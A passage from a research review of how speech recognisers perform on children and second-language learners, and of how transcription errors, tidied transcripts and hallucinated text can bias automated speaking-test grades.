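Pasketti-word's WER is still almost three times as high at ages 3 to 4 as at 5 to 7, so a complete lack of children in the training data cannot be the only cause of the age gradient. But the youngest children were also the least represented of the three younger groups, with 27 hours of speech in Li's training data, compared with 72 hours from ages 5 to 7 and 180 hours from 8 to 11. The tasks also differed, since the children aged 8 to 11 mostly read longer texts aloud while the younger ones said single words and short phrases. For this reason, Li warns against attributing the whole gradient to development. Li's test data also included only 13 children aged 3 to 4, so a few unusually unclear speakers could have raised that group's error rate.

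Li then tested whether giving the recogniser the child's age reduces errors. Li trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on speech from all the children, and then added a separate adapter for each age group. The shared adapter cut the overall WER from 23.8% to 12.5%, and adding the age-group adapters lowered it only slightly further, to 12.3%.

Pasketti-word's error rate is almost the same for children aged 5 to 7 as for those aged 8 to 11, but the phonetic model's falls from 32% in the younger group to 21% in the older. The two models were trained differently, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the idea that a recogniser can use the rest of the sentence to guess a word the child pronounced unclearly. A test that marks pronunciation cannot rely on this context, because it needs to know which sounds the child made.

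The competition's scoring also ignored hesitations and mispronunciations, which a language test may need to capture. Flasterstein and colleagues explain that the reference transcripts contained only the words a child meant to say. A model could therefore score well while leaving out every "uh".

Error rates can be much higher on recordings unlike those a model has learned from. In *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, the competitor ZFTurbo reports a WER of 10.1% on recordings set aside from the training data and 20.4% on the competition's hidden test set. Classroom noise is a bigger problem. The overall winner's final model had a WER of 18.9% on one part of the competition's test data and 48.4% on the noisy classroom recordings. An off-the-shelf Parakeet model had WERs of 32.0% and 56.8% on the same two sets, so even the winning model removed only a small share of the errors in noisy classrooms. Schools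 often test a whole class in one room, so a developer would need recordings from such rooms to know how well a recogniser works there.

### Children speaking a second language

DrivenData's figures by age do not separate native speakers from learners. Researchers have studied young learners' speech in two shared tasks, competitions in which every team builds a recogniser for the same recordings. The 2020 task used Italian pupils' answers to school tests of English, and the 2021 task added their spoken German. Few results for such speech existed before these tasks. One recogniser had a WER of 33.0% on open-ended answers that school-age learners gave in a standardised English test. In 2020, the best entries made far fewer errors than the organisers' own recogniser, so better engineering could prevent some of the errors.

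The Italian recordings cannot show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the pupils' age, because they include no native-speaking children or adult learners for comparison. The reference transcripts are also uncertain, since transcribers often disagreed about what the pupils had said.

A Dutch collection called JASMIN-CGN has most of the groups needed for such a comparison: native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native children and adults. The speakers read texts aloud and talked to a machine. Feng and colleagues trained two recognisers on 423 hours of speech by native adults and ran both on every group. The results that follow are for the more accurate recogniser.

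| Group | Age | Reading aloud, WER (%) | Talking to a machine, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native children | 7–11 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Native teenagers | 12–16 | 14.0 | 22.8 |
| Native older adults | 65 and over | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| Non-native children | 7–16 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Non-native adults | 18–60 | 43.6 | 43.7 |

Among native speakers, the children had a much higher WER than the teenagers. Among non-native speakers, the children had a slightly lower WER than the adults, but the difference was not statistically significant. Native speakers were easier to recognise when they read aloud, but the task made almost no difference for non-native speakers. Feng and colleagues suggest that native speakers articulate more carefully when they read.

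The gap between native children and teenagers was larger for reading aloud (11.8 points) than for talking to the machine (7.2 points). After listening to a few of the children, Feng and colleagues thought loud voices and hesitant reading might be responsible. So reading aloud may help the recogniser less with a child who is still learning to read than with a fluent adult.

*Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) repeated the comparison with twelve recognisers, including systems from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among native speakers in the Netherlands, all twelve did worst on children. Among non-native speakers there, eleven did about equally well on children and adults. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 percentage points, and the largest between age groups was 16.1.

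The pattern was less clear in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, where most of the recognisers did make more errors on non-native children than on non-native adults reading aloud. Their error rates for non-native speakers were also about 6 to 15 points lower in Flanders than in the Netherlands. Perhaps age matters more when an accent causes fewer errors. But the speakers in the two places were different people, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain why those in Flanders were easier to recognise.

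How researchers prepare the recordings can affect the WER as much as the speaker's age does. Zhang and colleagues cut their recordings into single utterances. When they joined the utterances back into long recordings, Whisper-large-v2's WER fell by an average of 12.2 points, probably because the model had more context. Sentences of fewer than five words also had higher error rates with every recogniser. This puts children at a disadvantage in language tests, where their answers are often only a few words long.

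### Whether age and accent add up

The Learning Agency thinks a child's developing articulation probably interacts with a regional or ethnic dialect and compounds the errors. If foreign accents had the same effect, non-native children should be much harder to recognise than either native children or non-native adults. Feng and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. JASMIN-CGN has no native adults under 65, so the check has to use native teenagers in their place, as Zhang and colleagues do in their comparison.

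For reading aloud, being a child raises the WER from 14.0% to 25.8%, and being a non-native adult raises it from 14.0% to 43.6%. If the two effects added up, the expected WER for non-native children would be

25.8 + 43.6 − 14.0 = 55.4%

If they multiplied, it would be

25.8 × 43.6 / 14.0 = 80.3%

They could also act independently on each word. A word that the recogniser already gets wrong because of an accent cannot become wrong a second time because of a high voice, so some of the errors would overlap. Treating the WER as the chance that a word is wrong, which is only approximately true, gives

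1 − (1 − 0.258) × (1 − 0.436) / (1 − 0.140) = 51.3%

The actual figure was 42.0%, lower than all three. It was also lower when the speakers talked to a machine, and for Feng and colleagues' other recogniser on both tasks. The effects of age and accent therefore appear to overlap almost completely, with childhood adding no further errors once a speaker has a foreign accent.

However, many of the non-native "children" may have been teenagers. Feng and colleagues give their ages as 7 to 16, while the native children were 11 at most. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) describes what seem to be the same 53 speakers as non-native teenagers aged 11 to 18. If half of them were teenagers, the WER expected from adding the two effects would fall from 55.4% to 49.5%. If nearly all of them were, it would be about 43.6%, close to the actual figure, and there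 would be no overlap between the effects to explain.

The children may also have spoken better Dutch than the adults. Of the 45 non-native adults, 35 were at A1 or A2, the two lowest CEFR levels, but the collection has no proficiency levels for the children. Greater fluency could have hidden the effect of the children's age.

Differences in transcription could also distort the comparison. One of Feng's co-authors had the impression that transcribers tidied up children's mistakes more than those of non-native adults, whose transcripts kept more restarts. This evidence is anecdotal, and it is hard to say which group's error rate such a difference would raise.

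The Dutch results therefore do not support the idea that age and accent multiply each other's effects, but they do not rule it out for young children. A proper test would compare native and non-native speakers of the same ages, with known proficiency, on the same tasks. For now, a company that tests eight-year-old learners has to measure its recogniser's error rate on its own candidates, because it cannot work out that rate from results for native children and adult learners.

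### Measuring gaps between several groups

Feng and colleagues use the word "bias" for the difference between a group's WER and that of the best-recognised group. This is an error-rate gap and not score bias, since nobody graded the speakers. Patel and colleagues compared several ways of combining such gaps into a single number for a whole recogniser. One of them is

overall bias = (1/G) × Σ (WER of group − WER of best group)

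where G is the number of groups other than the best one. A relative version divides each difference by the best group's WER. Other versions replace the best group with a standard one, in this case native adults from the collection that supplied the training data.

Patel and colleagues trained a recogniser on adult speech, then trained it again with copies of the recordings that had been sped up, slowed down or partly masked. The average word error rate (WER) for reading aloud across the five JASMIN-CGN groups fell from 40.0% to 37.2%, but the overall bias rose slightly, from 23.2 to 23.6 points.

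That small rise combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Native children's WER fell from 41.6% to 35.0%, and their gap with native teenagers narrowed from 20.1 to 16.6 points. Non-native adults' WER barely moved, from 57.2% to 57.5%, while native teenagers' WER fell, so the gap between them widened from 35.7 to 39.1 points. A developer who looked only at the overall bias would miss that the change had helped children but not adult learners.

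A recogniser can also have a low overall bias because it is inaccurate for everyone. When the speakers talked to a machine, Whisper-small had an overall bias of only 1.6 points relative to native adults, but its WER was 54.1% for those adults, who were recorded in telephone conversations, and 54.5% for native children. Patel and colleagues advise against relying on averages alone, and here the error rates for each group reveal the problem.

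## What recognisers leave out, correct or invent

Developers build most speech recognisers to produce text that is easy to read. These recognisers drop many hesitations, replace some ungrammatical phrases with correct ones, and occasionally add words that nobody said. Leaving out hesitations improves subtitles, but a speaking test is supposed to mark fluency and grammar, so it needs a transcript that keeps the hesitations and the grammatical errors.

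### Why transcripts come out tidier than speech

OpenAI trained Whisper on internet recordings and the text that came with them. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* that most of this text had no false starts or repetitions and gave numbers as digits. Whisper therefore learned from the text to leave out hesitations such as "um".

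The weight that recognisers give to likely sentences often helps with accented speech, but it can also change a learner's grammar. Kopparapu, Bhat and Panda (2024), in *Spoken Grammar Assessment Using LLM*, give the usual formula for a recogniser with a separate language model:

score of a sentence = log P(sentence | sound) + γ × log P(sentence)

The first term is the fit to the recording, the second is how likely the sentence is as a piece of text, and γ sets how much the second term counts. Kumar, Sirigiraju and colleagues (2023), in *Can the decoded text from automatic speech recognition effectively detect spoken grammar*, calculated the second term for several versions of one sentence. "Sam has met his girlfriend" scored −16.70, "Sam have met his girlfriend" −16.78 and "Sam has meet his girlfriend" −18.90, where a higher number means more likely. If γ is 1, the recogniser will write "has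 meet" instead of "has met" only if "has meet" fits the recording better by more than 2.2 points. For "have met", the margin is only 0.08. In their example recordings, a recogniser kept "have met" but changed "has meet" to "has made".

"Has made" is neither what the speaker said nor the correct answer. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) describes the same possibilities for slips of the tongue. If someone says "Dad" but means "Mom", the recogniser may write "Dad", "Mom" or another likely word, such as "Tom".

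Whisper has no separate language model, but it chooses each word partly based on the words it has already produced, which has a similar effect. Kumar and Yarra (2025) tested five recognisers in *SGED-Probe* and found that those that work this way were biased towards grammatically correct text.

### Missing hesitations and repetitions

Ma and colleagues ran a small Whisper model on answers to Linguaskill, a Cambridge test of English. They then fine-tuned it on 17 hours of learners' answers with word-for-word transcripts.

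| Kind of word | In the human transcripts | Kept by the original model | Kept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitations ("um", "uh") | 2,661 | 5 | 2,213 |
| Repetitions, false starts, "you know" | 2,201 | 583 | 1,935 |
| Numbers | 421 | 220 | 388 |
| Half-spoken words | 358 | 0 | 55 |

After fine-tuning, deletions fell from 10.7% of words to 1.7%, but substitutions barely changed, from 4.5% to 4.3%. The table has no category for grammar errors, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning also preserved learners' grammar. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) found that including hesitations in the training transcripts improved recognition of the other words.

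Many commercial recognisers have a setting that keeps fillers. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested it on four services, using recordings of 22 L2-ARCTIC speakers telling a story about two people who mix up their suitcases. Whisper has no such setting, so McGuire gave it a prompt containing "um" and "uh". The table shows the results with the setting or prompt in use. A revision is a phrase that the speaker abandons and restarts in different words.

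| Recogniser | Fillers written (157 spoken) | Repetitions kept (40 spoken) | Accuracy on revisions (%) | Match error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 155 | 9 | 60.8 | 9.6 |
| Deepgram | 112 | 31 | 80.9 | 8.5 |
| RevAI | 152 | 32 | 81.0 | 6.3 |
| Speechmatics | 132 | 26 | 77.4 | 7.5 |
| Whisper | 64 | 25 | 80.5 | 9.0 |

AssemblyAI wrote almost the right number of fillers but dropped more than three-quarters of the repetitions. A test that used it would make learners who repeat themselves look more fluent than learners who say "um". In a few recordings, AssemblyAI and RevAI wrote up to two and a half times as many fillers as the speaker said. McGuire could not always tell "uh" from "a" by ear, so some of the extra fillers may be articles that the learner used correctly. The sample is small, with 26 minutes of speech and repetitions from only 12 of the speakers.

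When a recogniser leaves out hesitations, the fluency mark can go up or down. It will rise if the grader counts fillers and repetitions, because the transcript contains fewer of them, and fall if the grader uses speaking rate, because the transcript contains fewer words for the same time. If the grader measures pauses from the gaps between transcribed words, a missing "um" may also make a pause look longer.

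The same problem affects reading tests. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* found that when Whisper transcribed Dutch children reading aloud, it most often left out short words such as "de" (the) and "en" (and), which children often repeat. Leaving out these repetitions makes a hesitant reader seem more fluent.

Tidying can also erase a grammar error from the transcript. Ma and colleagues note that "$20" doesn't show whether the learner said "twenty dollars" or "twenty dollar", a common beginner's mistake.

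### Corrected grammar

Kopparapu and colleagues recorded a short passage with different combinations of right and wrong words, such as "it was" and "it am". Whisper transcribed 46% of the 137 usable recordings as spoken. A recogniser whose language model they had trained on every possible version of the passage got 84.7% right, but this method can't be used for free-speaking tasks, where nobody knows the wording in advance. Some of Whisper's failures were plain errors rather than corrections, such as changing a correct "a late afternoon" to "the late afternoon" in one recording.

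They also had students read a paragraph aloud and choose the right word at several points, while a linguist marked the choices. Of the 16 students with published results, the marks based on Whisper's transcripts were too low for ten and too high for only three, even though silent correction should raise marks. This is probably because the scoring gave a point for each correct word in the transcript, so a student lost a point whenever Whisper missed or mistranscribed a correct choice. Silent correction would be more likely to raise marks if the scoring counted mistakes instead.

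Kumar and colleagues tested whether software could find spoken grammar errors from a transcript. Thirteen Indian college students read 4,110 sentences, about three-quarters of them ungrammatical, and a grammar checker judged the transcripts from three recognisers. Averaged over three types of question, the checker judged 52.3% of sentences correctly with Whisper's transcripts and 58.0% with those from wav2vec 2.0, even though Whisper had the lower word error rate (11.9% against 19.7%).

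The checker itself was poor, however. On the exact text that the students read, it was right only 60.4% of the time, less than the roughly 64% that calling every sentence wrong would have averaged. Better checkers exist. *Automatic Grammatical Error Detection of Non-Native Spoken Learner English* reports that a checker fine-tuned on learners' speech did as well on human transcripts of speech as a standard one did on writing, although recognition errors were still an obstacle.

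Recognition errors can also create grammar errors that the learner did not make. *End-to-End Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who says "rest" instead of "rested" in a sentence about a cat on a mat. If the recogniser writes "rat" for "cat" and drops a "the", the learner may get three corrections, two of them for the software's mistakes. On one set of Speak & Improve recordings, 58.0% of the corrections from the paper's most precise system matched those of human annotators, and the system found 26.6% of the annotators' corrections. Not all the mismatches come from recognition, since a sentence can often be corrected in more than one way. But a learner who relied on this feedback would miss most of their errors and might try to fix some they never made.

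### Words that nobody said

Whisper sometimes writes whole phrases that have no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recording in which the speaker mentioned falling ill and Whisper added that they had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

Mei and colleagues tested six recognisers on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and with a control group. They found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. It appeared in at least 56 of 6,185 recordings (0.9%), and 53 of the 56 were of people with aphasia. Whisper was more likely to invent text when more of the recording contained no speech, after they allowed for aphasia, background noise and recording length. They estimated that each extra ten percentage points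 of silence raised the odds by about 24%.

The 0.9% may not apply to a language test today, because learners of English do not have aphasia and the transcripts date from October 2023. But beginners pause often, and a test that records for a fixed time captures silence after every short answer.

Prompting Whisper to keep hesitations can also make it invent text. When McGuire used the prompt "um, uh", Whisper added a sentence about picking the right suitcase to one learner's story and repeated a phrase about the airport in another's. A more explicit instruction to include fillers produced a sign-off from a YouTube video. The prompt that worked best also contained words from the story, such as "suitcase" and "city". McGuire chose it by trying several prompts on the same recordings, so Whisper would probably do worse on a test with new questions than it does in the table above.

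Phrases that the recogniser invents are usually fluent, correct English, so they can raise marks for grammar, vocabulary and length. Off-topic ones can lower the mark for relevance. A phrase repeated over and over makes the learner's vocabulary look limited.

### Answers with no transcript

Sometimes a recogniser produces nothing, or stops partway through. RevAI rejected recordings shorter than two seconds until McGuire added silence to the end, and one-word answers can be that short. Adding silence would be risky with Whisper, which often invents text in recordings with long silences. Mei and colleagues found that the default version of Microsoft's Azure recogniser stopped early at long pauses, so they used a different version. In a test, a beginner who stopped to think could lose the rest of the answer.

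The missing words would lower marks for content and length. They could raise the grammar mark if the grader counts errors, because it would miss any in the untranscribed part. The fluency mark could also rise if the grader ignores everything after the last transcribed word, including the long pause. Researchers who remove blank transcripts before comparing groups would not see the harm to these speakers.

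### How a tidied transcript can have a low error rate

One learner in McGuire's study described the moment when the two characters open their suitcases. The table compares a human transcript of part of the sentence with Whisper's output. It also gives the WER against both the word-for-word transcript and a fluent version, "they found out they pick up the wrong suitcase", which omits the false start.

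| Transcript | Text | WER, word-for-word reference (%) | WER, fluent reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | they found out it it's just they pick up the wrong suitcase | 0 | – |
| Whisper with prompt | they found out it just they pick up the wrong suitcase | 8.3 | 22.2 |
| Whisper without prompt | they found out that they picked up the wrong suitcase | 33.3 | 22.2 |

Without the prompt, Whisper changed "pick" to "picked" and removed the false start. A grammar checker would find no error, so the grammar mark could go up, but a teacher reading the transcript would not see that the learner had used the wrong tense here. Earlier in the story, the learner also said "pick up" where the past tense was needed, and Whisper did not correct that error, so the teacher would see an isolated slip instead of a pattern. The corrected transcript also has ten words instead of twelve, which lowers the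 measured speaking rate by a sixth.

The two Whisper transcripts have the same WER against the fluent reference, although only one keeps the tense error. If the reference had also corrected "pick" to "picked", the transcript without the tense error would have the lower WER, 11.1% compared with 33.3%.

The results of real evaluations depend on such choices too. On the general Linguaskill answers, the original Whisper model had a WER of 10.3% when Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's text clean-up rules, which ignore hesitations. The WER rose to 16.4% when they counted missing hesitations as errors and required numbers to be written as spoken. In *Speak & Improve Challenge 2025*, Qian, Knill and colleagues (2024) set competition rules that let a recogniser leave out hesitations and half-spoken words without penalty. Their own recogniser had a WER of 10.4% under these rules, but this figure does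 not measure how many hesitations it kept.

The choice of how far to clean transcripts can change which recogniser looks best. On the speech of people with aphasia, Mei and colleagues found that Whisper was more accurate than Amazon's recogniser when they cleaned the transcripts as little as possible, and less accurate when they also removed fillers, fragments and repetitions. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about transcript style preferred the tidiest version because it best reflected what they meant to say. A learner dictating a message might well agree, but examiners need to know what the learner actually said. A testing company therefore has to check separately how many hesitations, repetitions and grammar errors its recogniser preserves.

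## How transcription errors reach the grade in free-speaking tests

A wrong word in the transcript changes a learner's grade only if it changes a feature that the grader uses. Some features are much more sensitive to recognition errors than others, so the same recogniser's errors may affect two tests' grades very differently. Developers can train the grader on the recogniser's transcripts, which corrects for the errors made on an average candidate. But this does not correct for the extra errors on groups that the recogniser handles badly, and those errors can bias the groups' scores.

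### Which features a wrong word changes

Suppose a test asks about family meals, and a learner says "my mother cooks rice with beans". The recogniser outputs "my mother looks nice with beans". Two of the six words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 33.3%.

| Feature | From the correct words | From the recogniser's words |
|---|---|---|
| Average loudness | 62 decibels | 62 decibels |
| Words per second | 2 | 2 |
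| Number of different words | 6 | 6 |
| Kind of word after the verb | noun | adjective |
| Words about food | 3 | 1 |

Loudness does not depend on the transcript, and the speaking rate stays the same because both errors are substitutions. If the recogniser dropped "with", the rate would fall to 1.7 words per second, so timing features are sensitive to deletions and insertions but hardly at all to substitutions. Vocabulary and grammar features depend on which words appear, so a measure of how rare the learner's words are would change in this example. The errors affect relevance to the question most, because only a few words in an answer indicate its topic and the recogniser has replaced two of the three.

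Kopparapu and colleagues argue that a grammar score based on a transcript will differ from the true score unless the word error rate is zero. The sentence about rice is an exception because both versions are grammatical, so a grader that counts grammar mistakes would find none in either.

Measures of linguistic complexity, such as clause length or variety of vocabulary, remain fairly reliable at moderate error rates. In *The Impact of ASR on the Automatic Analysis of Linguistic Complexity*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) computed 30 of these measures from both human and recogniser transcripts. The speakers were German high-school and university students who talked in English for a few minutes, and the WERs were 18.2% and 17.3%. The two versions of each measure had an average correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that both ranked the students identically. All but two of the correlations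 were above 0.7. The two exceptions were measures of sentence structure, namely how often a noun had a phrase attached after it and how many main clauses there were per sentence. Most of the recogniser's errors involved hesitations and short grammatical words such as "a" and "the", which probably explains why the vocabulary measures remained reliable.

With a correlation of 0.78, many students could still change rank. The correlation also cannot show whether the recogniser made everyone's English look simpler, because a uniform change leaves the ranking intact. Since all the students had German as their first language, the results cannot be used to compare L1 groups. Even among these students, individual speakers' WER ranged from 7.5% to 34.7%.

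Scores for content can suffer much more. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (Louw, Sharratt and colleagues, 2025) studied South African children aged four and five, who told a story from pictures in their home language and then answered ten questions about it. The recogniser was trained on only five minutes of children's speech in each language, and its error rate, counted in letters rather than words, was 28% for Afrikaans and 34% for isiXhosa. A simple linear grader used features such as the length of the story and how often the child said particular words (e.g. "cat"). The table shows how much of the variation in human scores the grader explained.

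| Score | Language | Human transcripts (%) | Recogniser's transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | Afrikaans | 27 | 20 |
| Storytelling | isiXhosa | 49 | 32 |
| Comprehension | Afrikaans | 28 | 3 |
| Comprehension | isiXhosa | 38 | 10 |

Comprehension may have lost more because an answer to a question like "why does the cat jump?" can depend on one or two words, while a story offers many chances to catch the important ones. A large language model that graded English translations of the transcripts lost less. For Afrikaans comprehension, the share it explained fell from 29% to 20%, and Louw and colleagues think the translation software may have repaired some of the errors. For isiXhosa comprehension, it explained less than 10% with either transcript. Each test set had only 28 children, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the linear grader lost accuracy on both scores in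 both languages.

### Two recognisers with the same correlation

The 2018 study by Knill and colleagues is still the most direct test of how recognition errors affect grades, because it compared two recognisers of very different accuracy on the same candidates. The 226 candidates had taken BULATS, a Cambridge test of business English. They had six first languages between them and were spread fairly evenly across the CEFR levels. The weaker recogniser, trained on 108 hours of test recordings by Gujarati speakers along with recordings of meetings among mostly non-native speakers, had a WER of 47.5%. The better one, trained on 334 hours of test recordings by speakers of 28 first languages, had a WER of 30.4%. Knill and colleagues trained a separate version of the grader on each recogniser's transcripts and compared each version's scores with the marks of expert examiners.

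| Features in the grader | Correlation with experts, weaker recogniser | Correlation with experts, better recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and fluency | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Grammar | 0.792 | 0.833 |
| Both | 0.847 | 0.865 |

With sound and fluency features, the automatic scores had the same correlation with the experts' marks whichever recogniser was used. Ordinary BULATS examiners' marks had a correlation of 0.848 with the experts' marks, so the automatic scores agreed with the experts about as well as the ordinary examiners did, even when the recogniser made nearly one error for every two words.

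The results from the two recognisers diverged once the grader used grammar. Software analysed the structure of each transcribed sentence and labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or past-tense verb, and the grader used the frequencies of 137 such labels. Adding these frequencies to the sound and fluency features raised the correlation by 0.011 when the transcripts came from the better recogniser and lowered it by 0.007 when they came from the weaker one. (The paper's text gives both changes as 0.1, but its table shows the smaller figures.) With 226 candidates, changes this small could be due to chance. When the grader used grammar alone, the correlation was 0.792 with the weaker recogniser's transcripts and 0.833 with the better one's, which is stronger evidence that the weaker recogniser was losing useful information.

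The sound and fluency features may have been resilient partly because they came from all sections of the test, including one in which candidates read sentences aloud. The grammar features came only from the free-speaking sections. A test with only free speaking might depend more on the recogniser.

An answer that ignores the question should get no marks, however fluent it is, so Knill and colleagues also tested software that detects such answers. Their BULATS recordings contained no off-topic answers, so they made some by pairing questions with answers to other questions. The table gives the detection scores, where 1 is perfect.

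| Question | Source of the off-topic answers | Weaker recogniser | Better recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Questions used in training | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Used in training | New questions | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| New | Questions used in training | 0.855 | 0.883 |
| New | New questions | 0.751 | 0.758 |

The better recogniser improved results in all four cases, but a new question worsened them more than a poor transcript did. The off-topic answers were also on entirely different subjects, which leaves plenty of clues even when many words are transcribed wrongly. A few recognition errors could matter more when a learner slightly misunderstands the question, because the answer may still contain most of the expected words.

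### What a confidence filter discards

Learners who practise on such systems also want to know which words they got wrong, but recognisers tend to make more errors on the words that learners mispronounce. Knill and colleagues' better recogniser misrecognised 22.7% of all words (not counting insertions), but 29.0% of mispronounced words and 33.1% of words involved in a grammar mistake. Feedback based on these transcripts would often correct something the learner never said.

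One study tested giving feedback only on words with a confidence score of at least 0.9. Among words that passed this filter, the error rate was 7.3% for mispronounced words and 6.3% for words with grammar mistakes.

The cost is that the system can say nothing about the other words. Knill and colleagues give the number of errors as well as the rate, which makes it possible to estimate how many words the filter removed:

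mispronounced words before filtering = 993 errors / 0.290 ≈ 3,420

mispronounced words after filtering = 128 errors / 0.073 ≈ 1,750

The confidence filter discarded about 1,670 words, or roughly half, including 865 recognition errors and about 800 words the recogniser had got right. Some of the 865 were never in the transcript, since Knill and colleagues gave deleted words a confidence of 0. A learner would still get no feedback on about half of their mispronunciations. This may be acceptable on a practice website, where a false correction is more confusing than a missing one. But in a test, a pronunciation mark based only on the remaining words would miss many of the mistakes it is supposed to measure.

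### Evidence from newer graders

Recognition accuracy does not seem to predict how well automatic scores agree with human ones across different tests. *The human–machine correlation in automated speech evaluation* (2026) pooled 392 correlations from 67 studies of English learners and found an average of 0.654. Systems with a lower WER had slightly higher correlations, but the relationship was not statistically significant. This fits the 2018 result. However, the pooled studies had different candidates and tasks, so a lower WER in one of them may only mean that its recordings were easier to transcribe.

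Agreement with human marks was highest for delivery, which combines fluency and pronunciation (0.784), and lower for content (0.574) and for grammar and vocabulary (0.499). Recognition errors may explain part of this pattern, but grammar and content are also harder to reduce to a few numbers than speaking rate, even with a perfect transcript.

Many newer graders are language models that take the whole transcript as input, so all their evidence comes from the recogniser. Qian and colleagues built one for the Speak & Improve competition, using the Whisper transcripts with a WER of 10.4%. Its scores correlated with human marks at 0.746, and 73.3% were within half a CEFR level. The correlation is lower than in the BULATS experiment, even though the WER is much lower. One likely reason is that 87% of the Speak & Improve speakers were between B1 and B2+, and a narrow range of ability lowers a correlation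 even if the scores are just as accurate.

Researchers often argue that the recogniser's errors build up in later steps, so a grader should work directly from the sound. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Session-Level Spoken Language Assessment with a Multimodal Foundation Model via Multi-Target Learning* and built such a grader for the Speak & Improve recordings. Its typical error was 0.360 points, on a scale where one CEFR level is worth 1 point. The winning entry in the Speak & Improve competition, which used separate components for recognition and grading, had a typical error of 0.364. That entry also used some information from the audio, so the two results don't strictly compare sound with text. Still, their similarity gives little reason to think that recognition errors cause much of the remaining disagreement with examiners for the average candidate.

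Text-based graders can rely too much on the length of the transcript, so missing words can lower the grade. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) found this problem in their own grader in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*. Examiners' marks had a correlation of 0.659 with the number of words, because better speakers tend to say more. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.872, even though word count was not one of its input features. Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model never trained on the marks, was closer to the examiners, at 0.733.

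Gao and colleagues then trained the grader to minimise

loss = −correlation(scores, examiners' marks) + λ × correlation(scores, word count)

where a larger λ gives a bigger penalty for following the word count. With λ at about 0.13, the grader relied on length no more than the examiners' marks did, and its agreement with examiners stayed competitive. Their aim was to stop candidates from gaining marks simply by talking for longer. But a grader that rewards length will also take marks away from a learner whose words the recogniser deletes.

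### Why retraining the grader does not protect a group

Suppose that a grader uses only the number of words in the transcript:

score = a + b × words in the transcript

Here b is the value of each extra word. On average, the recogniser loses d words per answer across all candidates in the training data, and d(g) words per answer in group g. A candidate in group g who says x words therefore appears to have said x − d(g).

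Training chooses a so that the average score equals the examiners' average mark. This in effect adds b × d to everyone's score, to make up for the words that the average candidate loses. But members of group g have lost b × d(g), so their scores are off by

shift = b × d − b × d(g) = −b × (d(g) − d)

If a company switches to a worse recogniser that loses ten more words from every candidate and retrains the grader on its output, the average loss d and the group's loss d(g) both rise by ten, so the shift stays the same. Training on the recogniser's output therefore corrects for the average error but not for a group's excess over that average.

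In a hypothetical example, two groups of equal size consist entirely of speakers at B1, which is worth 3 points, and each speaker says 100 words. The recogniser loses 10 words from each answer in group 1 and 25 in group 2. One band equals 1 point, and each word is worth 0.05 points.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 100 | 100 |
| Words lost | 10 | 25 |
| Average loss in training | 17.5 | 17.5 |
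| Shift (bands) | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| Score | 3.375 | 2.625 |

Equally able speakers end up with grades 0.75 of a band apart. Group 1 gains from the correction because it restores more words than the group lost.

If only one candidate in ten belongs to group 2, the average loss is 11.5 words. Group 1's grades are then 0.075 of a band too high and group 2's are 0.675 too low. The gap between the groups is still 0.75 of a band, but the error for each group 2 candidate is now nine times that for each group 1 candidate.

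This shift would barely lower the grader's correlation with examiners, which is the usual check on a grader. Suppose examiners' marks have a standard deviation of one band and the automatic scores match them perfectly apart from the shift. The correlation is still 0.94 if the two groups are equal in size, and 0.98 if one group makes up a tenth of the candidates. The equal correlations in the BULATS experiment therefore do not show that both recognisers were equally fair. Knill and colleagues did not break the scores down by first language. All the test recordings used to train their weaker recogniser came from Gujarati speakers, so it may well have lost more words for some groups than for others.

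The size of the gap in this example depends on assuming that the two groups have the same ability and say the same number of words, and that everyone in a group loses the same number. It also depends on the grader using no other features and having no information about which group a candidate belongs to. The assumed losses are extreme. In the BULATS recordings, the better recogniser deleted 19.9% of the words of beginners (A1) and 7.7% of those of near-native speakers (C1 and C2), and the gap between groups of equal ability would probably be smaller. Most graders also give weight to many features, so each lost word would affect the grade less.

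With several features, the total shift is the sum of the shifts from each one, and these can offset each other. Suppose the grader also deducts 0.1 of a band for each hesitation, and 5 of the 15 extra words that group 2 loses are hesitations. Group 2 then regains half a band, and the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25. Tidied transcripts can therefore hide some of the harm that deletions do. If the grader instead adds 0.05 of a band for each different word, and the extra losses include four words that appear nowhere else in the answer, the gap grows from 0.75 to 0.95. It would widen further if the missing words also made the measured pauses longer.

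A more flexible grader could also learn to recognise the group from its typical errors and add back the right number of words. It would need enough marked answers from that group in its training data, which a small minority may not supply.

The patent *Computer-implemented systems and methods for estimating word accuracy for automatic speech recognition* describes a system that estimates how accurate each transcript is and switches to an alternate scoring model if the estimate is too low. If the alternate model relied mainly on loudness and timing, recognition errors would affect its scores less. But candidates with strong accents would be more likely to get a mark that doesn't reflect their vocabulary and grammar.

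### When recognition errors look like weak English

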